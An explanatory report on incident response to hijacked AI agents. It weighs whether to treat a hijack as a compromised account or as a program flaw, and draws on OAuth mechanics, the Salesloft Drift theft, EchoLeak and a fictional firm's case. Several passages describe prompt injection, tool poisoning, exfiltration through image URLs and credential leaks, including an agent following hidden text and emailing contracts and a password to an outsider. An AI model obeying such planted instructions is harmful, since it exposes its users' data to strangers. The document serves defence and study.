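# Responding to a hijacked AI agent as a compromised account

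## How an AI agent gets its access and how an outsider can take it over

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a mail program, a file search or a command line. Unlike a chatbot, which answers questions with text, an agent asked to move a meeting opens the calendar, writes to the other attendees and changes the entry. It needs permission to act on someone's behalf in services that other companies run. This permission is called delegated access, and the link through which the agent uses an outside service is called a connector.

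An outsider who hijacks an agent, meaning takes over its actions, can use that access. A hijack seldom requires breaking into anything, because often the outsider only has to put text where the agent will read it. Views differ on how a firm should respond. On one view, the firm should treat the agent like a stolen account. It works out everything the agent could reach, revokes its access, replaces exposed passwords and keys, looks for stolen data and warns the owners of the connected services. On a rival view, the agent is a faulty program whose credentials are intact, so repairing the program matters more than revoking anything. On another, the firm must clean the agent's memory and standing instructions as well as its credentials.

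Personal AI agents reached a mass market in the autumn of 2026. Meta released its agent, Muse, in the United States and Canada on 8 September. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told analysts that more than 10 million people had set one up by 21 October (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). His figure counts people who set up an agent, so it only loosely indicates how many mailboxes are connected to one. Muse sends email and books travel, and a quarter of its adopters use it daily. OpenAI launched a competitor, Dots, on 29 September and extended it to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December (OpenAI, 2026, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). Both products can access emails, logins and calendar events (Parvez, 2026, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*). They also work unattended. A user can give a Dot a standing assignment, such as watching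 an internet bill, and close the app (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). An outsider could then hijack the agent while nobody is watching the screen.

### From consent to request

Larkmoor is a fictional twelve-person firm that makes lighting controls. Its office manager uses an AI assistant with connectors to the firm's mailbox, its document store and the code host where its developers keep their software.

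The oldest way to give a program access to a mailbox is to hand over the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, the standard that replaced this practice (edited by Hardt, 2012), opens by listing its drawbacks. The program has to store the password, and it gets access to the whole account, with no limit on time or subject. The owner can cut off one program only by changing the password, which cuts off all the others too. A break-in at any one of them exposes everything the password protects.

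OAuth puts a separate credential in the password's place. At Larkmoor the mailbox connection came about like this:

1. The manager clicked "connect mailbox" in the assistant's settings. The assistant's software sent her browser to the mail provider's sign-in page, together with a list of the scopes it wanted. A scope is a stated limit on access, and these were "read mail" and "send mail".
2. She signed in on the provider's page and approved the list. Her password went to the provider and nowhere else. The provider recorded her consent, and this record is the OAuth grant. It then sent her browser back to the assistant with a short code.
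3. The assistant's software identified itself to the provider, handed in the code and received two credentials: an access token, usually short-lived, and a longer-lived refresh token.
4. Now, whenever the agent searches the mailbox, the connector attaches the access token to the request. The mail service checks the token and, if it is valid, returns the messages.
5. When the access token expires, the connector shows the refresh token to the provider's authorization server, the machine that issues tokens, and gets a new access token. The manager does not have to approve anything again.

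Refresh tokens are optional in the standard, and a connector never sends one to the service that holds the data. But if a provider issues them, a person can consent once and the agent can keep renewing its access long after they have forgotten about it.

Access tokens come in two designs. Some are only a reference that the service uses to look up the permission. Others contain the permission and a digital signature, so a service can check the token without contacting another system. This is one reason a token may keep working after its owner has revoked it. In either design, Hardt describes the token as representing a scope and a duration. The token doesn't specify a purpose, so permission to "read mail" covers both the message the manager wants summarised and the contract negotiations from three years ago.

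### Whose identity the agent uses

The mail service treats requests from Larkmoor's agent as having the manager's authority, within the scopes she approved, and whatever the agent sends goes out under her name.

The firm's administrator set up the document store differently. There the agent has its own identity, an account in the assistant's name that can access only the shared folders. OAuth supports this through what Hardt calls the client credentials grant, in which the application presents its own credentials because it acts on its own behalf or under an arrangement made with the provider in advance. No employee has to click through a consent screen, and the administrator can switch the account off without locking any person out. Consumer agents are also getting parts of a separate identity. Keverenge reports that Dots will soon get their own email addresses, but an address is much less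 than a full identity, and a Dot that has one may still work in its owner's other accounts with the owner's consent.

The assistant accesses the code host with a fixed key. A developer generated the key two years ago, pasted it into the assistant's settings and forgot about it. It never expires, and anyone who has it can open every repository the developer can. Agents also use saved passwords, which work in much the same way. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Dots can now sign in to websites through a password manager. The website receives a password login, without the scopes that an OAuth token would have carried.

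One agent often mixes these arrangements because services support different ones. After a hijack, responders may therefore have to deal with several kinds of access, each with a different owner and a different way to revoke it. The mix also affects who appears to have acted. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article by McKerchar for the security company Sophos, recommends an emerging method that passes the approving user's identity to the connected service. An auditor can then trace a request to a person, which a static key for a shared service account does not allow.

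### Planted instructions and poisoned tools

A language model receives the user's request, the developer's standing instructions and any document it is reviewing as one run of text, and it cannot reliably tell whose words count as instructions. Prompt injection exploits this. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines it as causing a model or application to treat content under an attacker's control as instructions. The survey calls the injection *indirect* when the instructions are in outside material such as a web page, an email, a code repository or the result of a tool call. The indirect form is the one that matters for a hijack, because the outsider needs no access to the agent.

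In a harmless case, the owner of a recipe website adds a line, in white text on a white page, asking any AI reader to recommend a pinch of cinnamon. When someone asks an agent to summarise the site's leek soup recipe, the summary includes cinnamon, and the person doesn't know why.

The harm a hijacked agent can do depends on what it has permission to do. Natanzi and Tang observe that the same words can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. The programmer Simon Willison coined the phrase "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Larkmoor's assistant does all three. McKerchar argues that people want agents precisely so that they will read private material, understand what comes in from outside and act on it, so the combination is not a configuration mistake.

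An outsider can also steer an agent by poisoning one of its tools. An agent chooses among its tools by reading short descriptions of what each one does and when to use it, so an outsider who can edit a description can steer the agent without planting anything in a document. Altering the tool's code or output also works. For example, if someone adds a sentence to a currency converter's description telling agents to round every sum up to the next whole number, every expense report from then on will be slightly too high. A planted document affects an agent that opens it, but a poisoned tool can affect every agent that has it installed, for as long as it stays installed. There is less published evidence on poisoned tools than on planted text. Natanzi and Tang list control over tool descriptions among an attacker's possible capabilities, and tampering with plug-ins among attacks on the software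 supply chain.

Other software running alongside an agent can also trigger it. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes research that the firm Manifold Security published in July 2026 on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. Manifold found that any other extension in the same browser could forge a mouse click to start one of the agent's built-in tasks, including reading the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. It rated the flaw as high severity, and as critical where the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, because the agent then read the data silently.

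That was a demonstration by researchers, and so are most of the well-known cases. McKerchar calls the threat "still mostly theory" in this sense and knows of no large, widely understood disaster at a company. He also cites a Google study from April 2026, which found prompt injections in public web pages, from pranks to attempts to steal data, and a 32% rise in malicious attempts between November 2025 and February 2026. That rise is weak evidence of how many attempts succeeded. More worryingly, human attackers who adapted their approach got past all twelve defences in tests that McKerchar attributes to Nasr and colleagues. Firms therefore have good reason to plan how they would respond to a hijack, even if few have experienced one.

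### Why the service receives a valid request

One Tuesday a supplier sends Larkmoor a revised parts specification. The manager saves it to a shared folder and asks the agent to compare it with last year's version. Neither she nor the supplier knows that an intruder in the supplier's systems has added a paragraph in small, pale type. The agent reads the paragraph and follows the instructions in it. It searches the mailbox for messages about contracts and opens a settings file at the code host, in which a developer once left the password to the firm's customer database. It emails the contracts and the settings file to an address outside the firm. Then it gives the manager an accurate comparison. On Thursday the bookkeeper finds a message in the Sent folder that nobody remembers writing.

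None of the three services malfunctioned. When the agent asked for the contract messages, the mail service confirmed that the token was genuine and in date and that its scope covered reading mail. In the sequence Hardt sets out, the service's last step is to validate the token and, if it is valid, serve the request. A request has no field for the reason behind it, so the service could not distinguish a search for contracts on an outsider's behalf from one on the manager's. The code host checked only whether the key was right.

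The outsider never held the mailbox token or signed in to anything at Larkmoor. The agent did the work from its usual servers, with its usual credentials. Programmers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that someone without authority tricks into using its authority on their behalf.

A stolen password tends to leave different evidence than a hijacked agent does. Microsoft's *Responding to a compromised email account* directs administrators to the sign-in records, which show the network address, location and time of each attempt and whether it succeeded. An intruder's sign-in from an unfamiliar country at four in the morning stands out in those records. The Larkmoor hijack added no sign-in by an intruder.

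### The ordinary response to a stolen account

Security teams have dealt with stolen accounts for decades and have a well-established routine. Microsoft advises administrators to disable the account first and keep it disabled until the investigation is over. If they can't disable it, they should reset the password, but not email the new one to the user, because the intruder may be reading the mailbox. They should then revoke the account's open sessions, which would otherwise let an intruder who is already logged in keep using the account.

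Much of the remaining work is finding what the intruder left behind. Microsoft's list includes devices registered for the second step of signing in, applications the user has consented to, administrative roles and mail-forwarding rules. App passwords, the separate passwords that some older programs use, need replacing by hand because resetting the main password does not revoke them. Forwarding rules deserve particular suspicion. *Mitigating the impact of incidents in M365*, from New Zealand's computer emergency team (CERT NZ), gives the example of an employee whose incoming mail is still sent to the attacker through such a rule. CERT NZ's checklist has nearly the same steps as Microsoft's, but it begins with reporting the incident and explicitly includes revoking refresh tokens.

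Neither checklist covers in detail the people outside the firm whose data the intruder may have read. The usual reference in the United States for that, and for how the steps fit together, is Special Publication 800-61 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Its third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), replaced the 2012 version in April 2025. Private firms can choose whether to use it.

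The 2012 version described incident response as a cycle that a specialist team went through when something happened, generally within a day or two. Nelson and colleagues consider this out of date because incidents are now frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months. They spread the work over the six functions of NIST's general cybersecurity framework. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, and Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. Their examples of incidents include account takeover, data breaches and ransomware.

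| Step | What it achieves | Place in SP 800-61r3 |
|---|---|---|
| End sessions, disable the account | Stops the intruder from going further | Respond: containment and eradication |
| Reset credentials | Makes the stolen password useless | Recover |
| Review activity | Establishes what happened, in what order, and to which systems | Respond: analysis |
| Remove what the intruder added | Closes the ways back in | Respond: eradication |
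| Notify | Lets affected people and authorities act | Respond: reporting and communication |

Nelson and colleagues warn that responders reviewing activity should look for signs of the intruder on other possible targets as well as the known ones. If responders search only superficially, they may underestimate the incident and let it continue elsewhere unnoticed. Nelson and colleagues defer to the applicable laws, regulations and contracts on notification.

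The publication deliberately omits detailed technical instructions because they change too quickly for a fixed document, and this limits its guidance on agents. Its definition of an incident covers what happened at Larkmoor on Tuesday. The definition includes any occurrence that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, and it does not require a stolen credential. But a firm can agree that it has had an incident and still not know whether to handle it as an account takeover.

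The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS Open, has tried to fill in some of the missing detail with its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), which adds AI-specific tasks to each NIST function. Under Respond, these include restoring a safe earlier version of the system, revoking leaked keys and coordinating disclosure to affected users. At Larkmoor, the database password in the settings file has clearly leaked, since it is now in a stranger's inbox, but "leaked" doesn't describe the mailbox token well, because the outsider used it without ever holding it.

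## The case for treating a hijacked agent as a compromised account

People who favour the account-compromise response would say it hardly matters that nobody stole the mailbox token of Larkmoor's assistant. On Tuesday an outsider chose what the assistant searched for and where it sent the results, and the mail service gave those requests the same access it would have given the manager. Because whoever steers an agent has its permissions, responders should assume that the outsider saw or changed everything those permissions allowed, and should clear an item only when they have evidence that it is safe.

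### The argument from permissions

Larkmoor's services checked only the credential. *AI Identity* (2026) describes the same gap in identity systems generally, which cannot detect when someone else has taken control of an agent. The services would certainly have refused the outsider only requests that exceeded the agent's permissions. For this reason Nakash (2026), in *The AI Agent Incident Response Runbook*, a guide from the security company Reco, recommends reading the granted scopes before anything else. They are the quickest way to see the most that an outsider could have reached.

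Responders also rarely know the cause at first. If a contract goes out to a stranger from an agent's mailbox, the agent may have followed a genuine request from its user or obeyed planted text, or a thief with a copy of its token may have sent the email without involving the agent. Nakash points out that all three can look like authorised activity in an application's log. Telling them apart takes time, and the access stays live while responders investigate. Nakash considers the most common failure to be that staff file the episode as a product bug, which leaves it waiting in the tool owner's queue.

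Revoking the agent's access cuts off the outsider in either kind of attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends revoking credentials at the start for a similar reason. It covers attackers who hide a dormant trigger in an agent system, and revocation takes away their authority even if nobody has found the trigger yet.

Presuming exposure has drawbacks. NHIMG's *How should security teams respond when a trusted SaaS integration is compromised?*, a guide by specialists in the identities that software uses, acknowledges that tighter containment often disrupts the business, particularly where customer service or finance depends on the connection. The presumption makes most sense when a false alarm would do far less harm than a missed exposure. A needless password change takes Larkmoor an hour, while failing to change an exposed password could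 give a stranger its customer database. The same caution would be wasted on an agent that can read only the firm's public brochures.

### Agencies and cloud providers that take this view

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, makes the argument with a hypothetical procurement agent that has broad access to a firm's finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, and can then change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The agencies also compare a compromised agent to an insider threat, because it has legitimate access and may appear to be working normally. They want firms to handle agents within their existing security frameworks and to test procedures for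 responding to a compromised agent, but leave the steps to the firms.

Microsoft has built the comparison into Entra, its service for managing sign-ins. Administrators get a report of "risky agents" much like the one for risky users. Microsoft tells them to select "Confirm compromise" once they have established that "the account is compromised", and its description of the "Confirm safe" button calls the agent a user. Confirming a compromise raises the agent's risk level to high, which triggers any blocking policy the organisation has set up. Microsoft warns that without such a policy, a compromised agent can keep its access indefinitely, even after the system has flagged it. The "Disable" button stops all the agent's sign-ins across Entra and connected applications.

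Google Cloud publishes more detailed instructions for a compromised agent identity. The administrator removes the identity by deleting its runtime instance, which is the running copy of the agent. If the agent used a service account (an account for software instead of a person), the administrator disables that account and its keys. The administrator can also check when the account and each key were last used to call a Google service. The administrator deletes the service account later, and only if confident that this is safe.

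When administrators suspect data theft, Google Cloud also advises them to revoke the roles of the identity named in the alert until the investigation is over, restrict access to the affected data, and scan that data for sensitive material, though the scan can be expensive. It recommends backing up the logs of affected resources but does not say whether to do so before deleting anything. Google calls these steps informal guidance and does not guarantee that they will work. It also asks administrators to investigate a finding before acting on it, which is more cautious than the advice to revoke first and find the cause later.

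In *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026), a guide to an agent that people run on their own machines, Microsoft's security researchers focus on credentials because the agent reads untrusted text while holding long-lasting credentials, so one malicious input can lead to lasting actions under a valid identity. McKerchar at Sophos recommends that security teams assume an outsider will eventually take over the model, and calls credentials the "crown jewels". Reco and other identity companies sell products for this problem, so their advice is partly marketing. The government agencies, which have no such interest, describe the danger in nearly the same way.

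### The Salesloft Drift theft

The main precedent, from August 2025, involves Drift, an AI chat product that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many of these companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records, so Drift's owner, the sales software company Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that gave access to their data.

Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, investigated how the thieves got the tokens, and Infosecurity Magazine's article *Salesloft* reports its findings. Between March and June 2025, the thieves had access to Salesloft's account on the code host GitHub, where they downloaded code and added a guest user. They then entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the tokens for its customers' connections. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft did not explain how the thieves had got into the GitHub account when it published these findings.

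From 8 to 18 August the thieves used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) concluded in Google's report on the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, that the thieves mainly wanted credentials. The thieves searched the stolen records for Amazon cloud keys, passwords, and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service.

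A sales database can contain passwords. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, explains that customers sometimes paste keys or logs into support tickets, which it kept in Salesforce. On 17 August the thieves copied the text of those tickets in just over three minutes. A Google Cloud spokesperson confirmed in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *At least 700 organizations potentially impacted by hack of Atlanta tech firm* (2025) that the data taken in the campaign contained victims' secrets.

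In this way, permission to read support tickets could turn into access to a company's servers or its customers' servers, even though Drift was connected to neither. A responder who listed only what the Drift token could access would have missed those servers.

On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens, and Salesforce removed the application from its marketplace. Salesloft wrongly indicated at the time that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August Larsen and colleagues reported that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift Email, and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens, disabled Workspace's connection to Drift, and advised Drift's customers to treat every token stored in or connected to the product as potentially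 compromised.

Drift could connect to 58 outside tools, according to CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift compromised en masse, impacting all third-party integrations*. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that the stolen tokens included some for Slack, Microsoft Azure, Amazon's file storage and OpenAI.

The usual victim count comes from Austin Larsen, who told Cybersecurity Dive that Google knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations". Google kept this estimate after it widened its advice. Others often drop the word "potentially" when they repeat the number. For example, Okta, which sells identity software, writes that the breach exposed more than 700 companies.

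### The response in order

Put together, the guidance for agents and the experience with Drift give a procedure of eight steps.

1. Stop the agent. This ends whatever it is doing now and any jobs it has lined up. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends blocking its outgoing traffic and freezing its task queues too. If responders don't know which agents the outsider controls, Microsoft describes a temporary hold on the sign-ins of every agent in the organisation.

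2. Save evidence. Responders copy the agent's conversation history, the documents it retrieved, its stored memory and its logs. Nakash adds the list of grants and connected accounts, which the firm will need when it works out whom to notify. Vendors hold many of the logs, and may delete them before the investigation is over.

3. List its access, to find out what to revoke and where to search. Nakash works outward from the scopes to the connected accounts, then to the data in those accounts, and only then to what the agent did. Ping Identity's *What the First AI Agent Hack Showed Us About Identity Security* adds two useful questions: which credentials could the software read or create, and which other systems would accept them? Responders also check for other copies of the same connection. If forty accounts have it, revoking one grant leaves 39 exposed.

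4. Revoke the access, so that neither the agent nor a thief with a copy of its token can use it again. Nakash prefers to revoke the grant or key itself. Suspending a person's whole account is blunter, and responders often try it too early. Even after revocation the agent's identity may keep its registration and the trust of other systems, so *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper from the OpenID Foundation, recommends removing a compromised identity completely.

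5. Rotate every secret that the agent could read. NHIMG advises starting with those it could open directly and moving outward to shared credentials. Cancelling an OAuth grant does nothing to a fixed key, and fixed keys are common. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that supply tools to agents. In that sample 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth.

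6. Search for theft. Responders look for large exports, outgoing messages and files shared with strangers, and check whether anyone has used the exposed secrets. They also search the data that left for further secrets, and rotate any that they find.

7. Notify the people and organisations affected. A customer whose key has leaked can replace it only after hearing about the leak, and the owner of a connected service can look for misuse in records that the firm can't see.

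8. Restore the agent with less access. The firm first closes the way in, for instance by removing the planted document or the poisoned tool. Nakash would then bring the agent back only with narrower scopes, a named owner and monitoring.

Whether to collect evidence before revoking access is a matter of judgement. In Nakash's checklist for the first fifteen minutes, responders export the grant details and available logs, then revoke access. But if the agent is exposing sensitive data or sending it out, Nakash recommends revoking access at once, and says any delay should be a deliberate decision with a time limit. Stopping the agent gives responders some time if planted text caused the problem, but not if a thief has copied the token, because the thief can use it without the agent running.

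At Larkmoor, the manager pauses the assistant on Thursday and saves its conversation history, the message from the Sent folder and the supplier's file. The access list contains the mailbox grant, the assistant's own account in the document store and the developer's key at the code host. The administrator revokes the grant and disables the account, and the developer replaces the key. The developer also changes the database password, which is now in the outsider's inbox, and checks the other repositories the key opened for more passwords. The firm checks the database for unfamiliar logins since Tuesday. It writes to the other parties to the contracts and to the supplier, who doesn't yet know about the intruder. When the assistant returns to service, it can read one folder, which no longer contains the supplier's file, and it no longer has permission to send mail.

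### How far the Drift precedent carries

In published accounts of the Drift theft, the thieves broke into a vendor, copied its tokens and ran their own scripts, without tricking a chatbot. They could have done the same to a company that sold calendar software. Someone who holds a token can send any request its scope allows, from any machine, for as long as the token works, but an outsider who plants text depends on what the agent does after reading it. The model may ignore the instructions or carry out only some of them, and it may have no tool that can send anything out. The Drift theft is therefore not evidence of how much of its access a hijacked agent typically uses. For planted text, "everything within its permissions" is an upper limit on the loss, which may be far smaller.

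The precedent applies much better to data that has already left. The outsider can use the database password in their inbox just as the Drift thieves could use any key they found in a support ticket. Drift also showed that the first suspected connection may be one of many. The precedent therefore strongly supports listing all the agent's access, rotating exposed secrets and searching the stolen data. It gives weaker support for revoking a token that the outsider never held, because the Drift thieves held the tokens.

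There are not yet enough real cases of hijacked agents to settle the matter. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 23 experts from universities and industry, found a large academic literature on attacks against AI but relatively few documented incidents in operation. Attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen credentials and tampering with software suppliers, which are cheaper and more reliable. The lack of incidents weakens any claim that experience has proved the account-compromise response for planted instructions. But if stolen credentials are the more common attack, responders have a reason to begin with that response, and a team that sees an agent's account behaving strangely should not rule out a stolen token merely because planted text is also possible.

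A confused-deputy attack can also lead to credential theft. ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026) summarises a demonstration by the security firm Zenity Labs on Amazon's platform for company agents. The researchers planted a prompt that made one publicly accessible agent reveal its temporary cloud credentials, then used those credentials outside the agent. The default permissions were so broad that the researchers could read the private conversations of every other agent in the same account and region, and alter those agents' memories. Responders who assumed that the credentials had not been stolen would have left the researchers with access until the credentials expired. This was a test on one platform with permissive defaults, so it shows that such an attack is possible but gives little indication of how common it is.

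### Whether the comparison encourages too small a response

Some identity specialists object to the comparison on practical grounds. NHIMG warns that security teams go wrong when they treat a compromised connection like a normal account compromise "and stop at token revocation". An attacker may have used the connection to read mail, call other services or obtain further credentials, and revoking one token undoes none of that. Nakash similarly argues that revocation keeps the damage from growing but cannot unsend a message or restore a file.

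The warning is sound, but it applies to a shortened version of the account-compromise response. Microsoft's checklist for a stolen mailbox already includes checking for forwarding rules and consented applications after the password reset. NHIMG's own remedy is to list everything the connection could reach, reissue credentials with narrower scopes and watch for unusual activity, which is most of the eight-step procedure. For agents, NHIMG recommends the same treatment as for any other compromised workload (a running piece of software), with an investigation that also covers prompts and tool calls.

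Cloudflare's response shows how much work can remain after a connection is revoked. Salesloft revoked the Drift connection on 20 August, three days before Cloudflare heard that it was a victim. Cloudflare still disabled the Drift user account, revoked the associated secrets and removed all Salesloft software, including browser extensions. It then disconnected every other outside service from its Salesforce account and reconnected them one by one with new secrets and stricter controls.

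Cloudflare's staff also wrote tools to search the stolen tickets for possible company credentials and found 104 of its API tokens, which let programs use Cloudflare's services. The revocation on 20 August did not affect these tokens because Cloudflare, not Salesloft, had issued them. Cloudflare rotated all 104 and notified the affected customers on 2 September. It found no suspicious activity involving the tokens, so it may have replaced them before anyone tried to misuse them.

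Few firms could write their own search tools in a week, and Larkmoor couldn't. Larsen and colleagues suggest TruffleHog, an open-source program that finds keys and passwords in text. The thieves also used TruffleHog, and Cloudflare found the program's name in its records of their activity.

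## The case for treating it as a flaw in a program whose credentials are intact

Suppose Larkmoor's administrator had only revoked the assistant's mailbox grant on Thursday. On Friday the manager clicks "connect mailbox" again, and the assistant receives new tokens with the same scopes. The supplier's file is still in the shared folder. The next time somebody asks about it, the assistant may search the mail for contracts again and send them to the same stranger. Replacing the tokens does not prevent this, because there was nothing wrong with the old ones.

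People who see a hijack as a flaw in a program argue that the outsider used the agent's authority without taking its credentials. They would therefore fix the flaw, reduce what the agent is allowed to do, and review the sessions in which it read the planted text.

### Hardy's compiler

The argument is older than AI agents. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging notes. The compiler also kept statistics in a system directory called SYSX, so Tymshare's staff gave it permission to write to any file in that directory. The company kept its billing records there too.

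One customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write the debugging notes there. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions and allowed the write, so the notes overwrote the billing records.

Nobody had stolen a password. The compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the staff who installed it, and Hardy explains that it had no way to specify which one to use for a given file. He finds that the obvious repairs fail. Refusing to write outside the customer's directory would break legitimate uses, and so would refusing to write in SYSX, because some people had proper access to it. Blocking the billing file by name would mean changing the compiler for every new sensitive file. Tymshare then let programs choose explicitly between two authorities, but some soon needed more than two.

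Hardy's own remedy is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer without access to the billing records could not give it one for those records.

Tymshare's staff could also have replaced the compiler's permission with an identical one, but the next customer to learn the file's name could then have destroyed the billing records again. The same argument applies against relying on new tokens for a hijacked agent.

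### How an agent differs from the compiler

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a modern version in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but leaves out the read-only limit. The payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment.

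The compiler followed fixed rules, while an agent's choices depend on the wording of everything it reads and vary from run to run. *Silent Egress* (2026) describes another difference between the two deputies: the compiler was confused about whom it was serving, while the agent is confused about what its user intended. Larkmoor's assistant was working for the manager throughout, but it treated a paragraph in the supplier's file as part of her request.

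*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses "confused deputy" more narrowly, for an agent that gives users access they lack. In its example, an employee asks for everyone's salaries, and the agent can open the personnel database although the employee can't. Making the agent act with the employee's own permissions would solve that problem, but it would not have helped Larkmoor, because the manager was entitled to read the contracts and send email.

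David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares planted instructions with SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published on 8 December 2025. In SQL injection, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can stop this by keeping commands and data apart, but a language model has no such separation. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Developers can repair a classical confused deputy, but they can only make attacks on a language model less likely and less harmful. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

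OpenAI has conceded much the same, saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). A vendor can close one path into or out of an agent, but the weakness that made the path useful remains, so cutting the agent's authority is the more important half of the remedy. David C passes on a rule from an online discussion: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. Under this rule, Larkmoor's assistant could not have searched the firm's mailbox while it was reading a supplier's file.

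### Closing the path and cutting the authority

Larkmoor would first remove the supplier's file from the shared folder and report the incident to the assistant's vendor, since only the vendor can change how the assistant handles documents. Adding a strict instruction to the agent's standing instructions is a weak defense. Quarkslab, a security company, told a demonstration medical assistant to open only the logged-in patient's records. This stopped the original attack, but planted text bypassed the instruction.

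A firmer approach is to check each action outside the model. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines three software kits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's toolkit. All three limit which tools an agent can use, but by default none checks the values the model gives those tools against a policy, so an agent allowed to issue refunds may be able to send one to any account.

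Mellafe Zuvic built a gate that checks every call against rules the operator wrote in advance. In a test with a simulated shop, a manipulated model output contained a call to redirect the shop's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain's default software carried out the call, but the gate blocked it. The gate also blocked all 48 calls in a fixed set of evasions, and all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that could read why earlier calls were blocked. The approach suits payouts because a shop has only one or two correct accounts. A list of permitted recipients would be harder to maintain for Larkmoor's email because the manager writes to new people every week.

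In SC Media's *After the identity fix*, Nik Kale, an engineer and a member of CoSAI, proposes splitting actions like these between the agent and a separate tool. The agent may draft a change, but the tool has to carry it out, after checking the state of the session and, where the stakes warrant it, asking a person. Planted text could still lead the agent to produce a draft. If Larkmoor's assistant had worked this way, the manager would have seen an email full of contracts waiting for her approval on Tuesday afternoon, before it was sent.

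Changing the model may also help. Mellafe Zuvic summarises tests of 27 models in which the twelve cheaper ones attempted the unauthorised action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for the fifteen flagship models. The figures measure attempts rather than successes, and some flagship models did badly.

Narrower permissions limit what a successful hijack can do. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, simulated a main agent that hands part of its work to a second agent, which an attacker then controls. The attacker could take all 8,100 available actions when the two agents shared one broad credential, but only 1.5 on average when the credential was limited to the delegated task. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on the same principles, and the environment was synthetic. The result also depends on how narrowly someone can describe the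 task. Permission only to read and compare two specific files would have prevented the Larkmoor theft, but permission to read and send mail would not, because the agent did nothing beyond that.

The last part of the response is to review the affected sessions. McKerchar observes that an injection confined to one session stops working when that session ends. The firm can then list the conversations in which the agent opened the supplier's file and check what it did in each, which is much less work than checking everything the agent's permissions allowed. Limiting the review this way is safe only if the planted text left nothing in the agent's memory, and some injections do leave something there.

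### EchoLeak, AgentFlayer and ShadowLeak

Security researchers disclosed three flaws in 2025 that fit Hardy's description. In each, planted text made an assistant collect private data and send it out as part of a web address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that opening an address sends the whole address to the server, which commonly records it. If the address contains a password, whoever runs the server now has it. Loading an image sends its address in the same way, so this can happen without anyone clicking a link.

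EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Word and Teams. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak*. An outsider emails an employee instructions for Copilot, worded as ordinary business prose. When the employee later asks Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieves the email together with internal material, follows the instructions, and puts sensitive details into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's software automatically loads the image through a Microsoft Teams service that its security settings allow. The attack had to get past a filter for planted instructions and another for outside links. According to a page also titled *EchoLeak* by Aim Labs, which discovered the flaw, the attack could have leaked anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any files it had fetched.

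Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found further problems in May, and finished the repair on its own servers before Aim published on 11 June. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, quotes Microsoft's statement that "no customer action is required". Microsoft knew of no customer attacked this way. Aim mentioned an optional setting that makes Copilot ignore email from outside the organisation. The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database at 7.5, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes.

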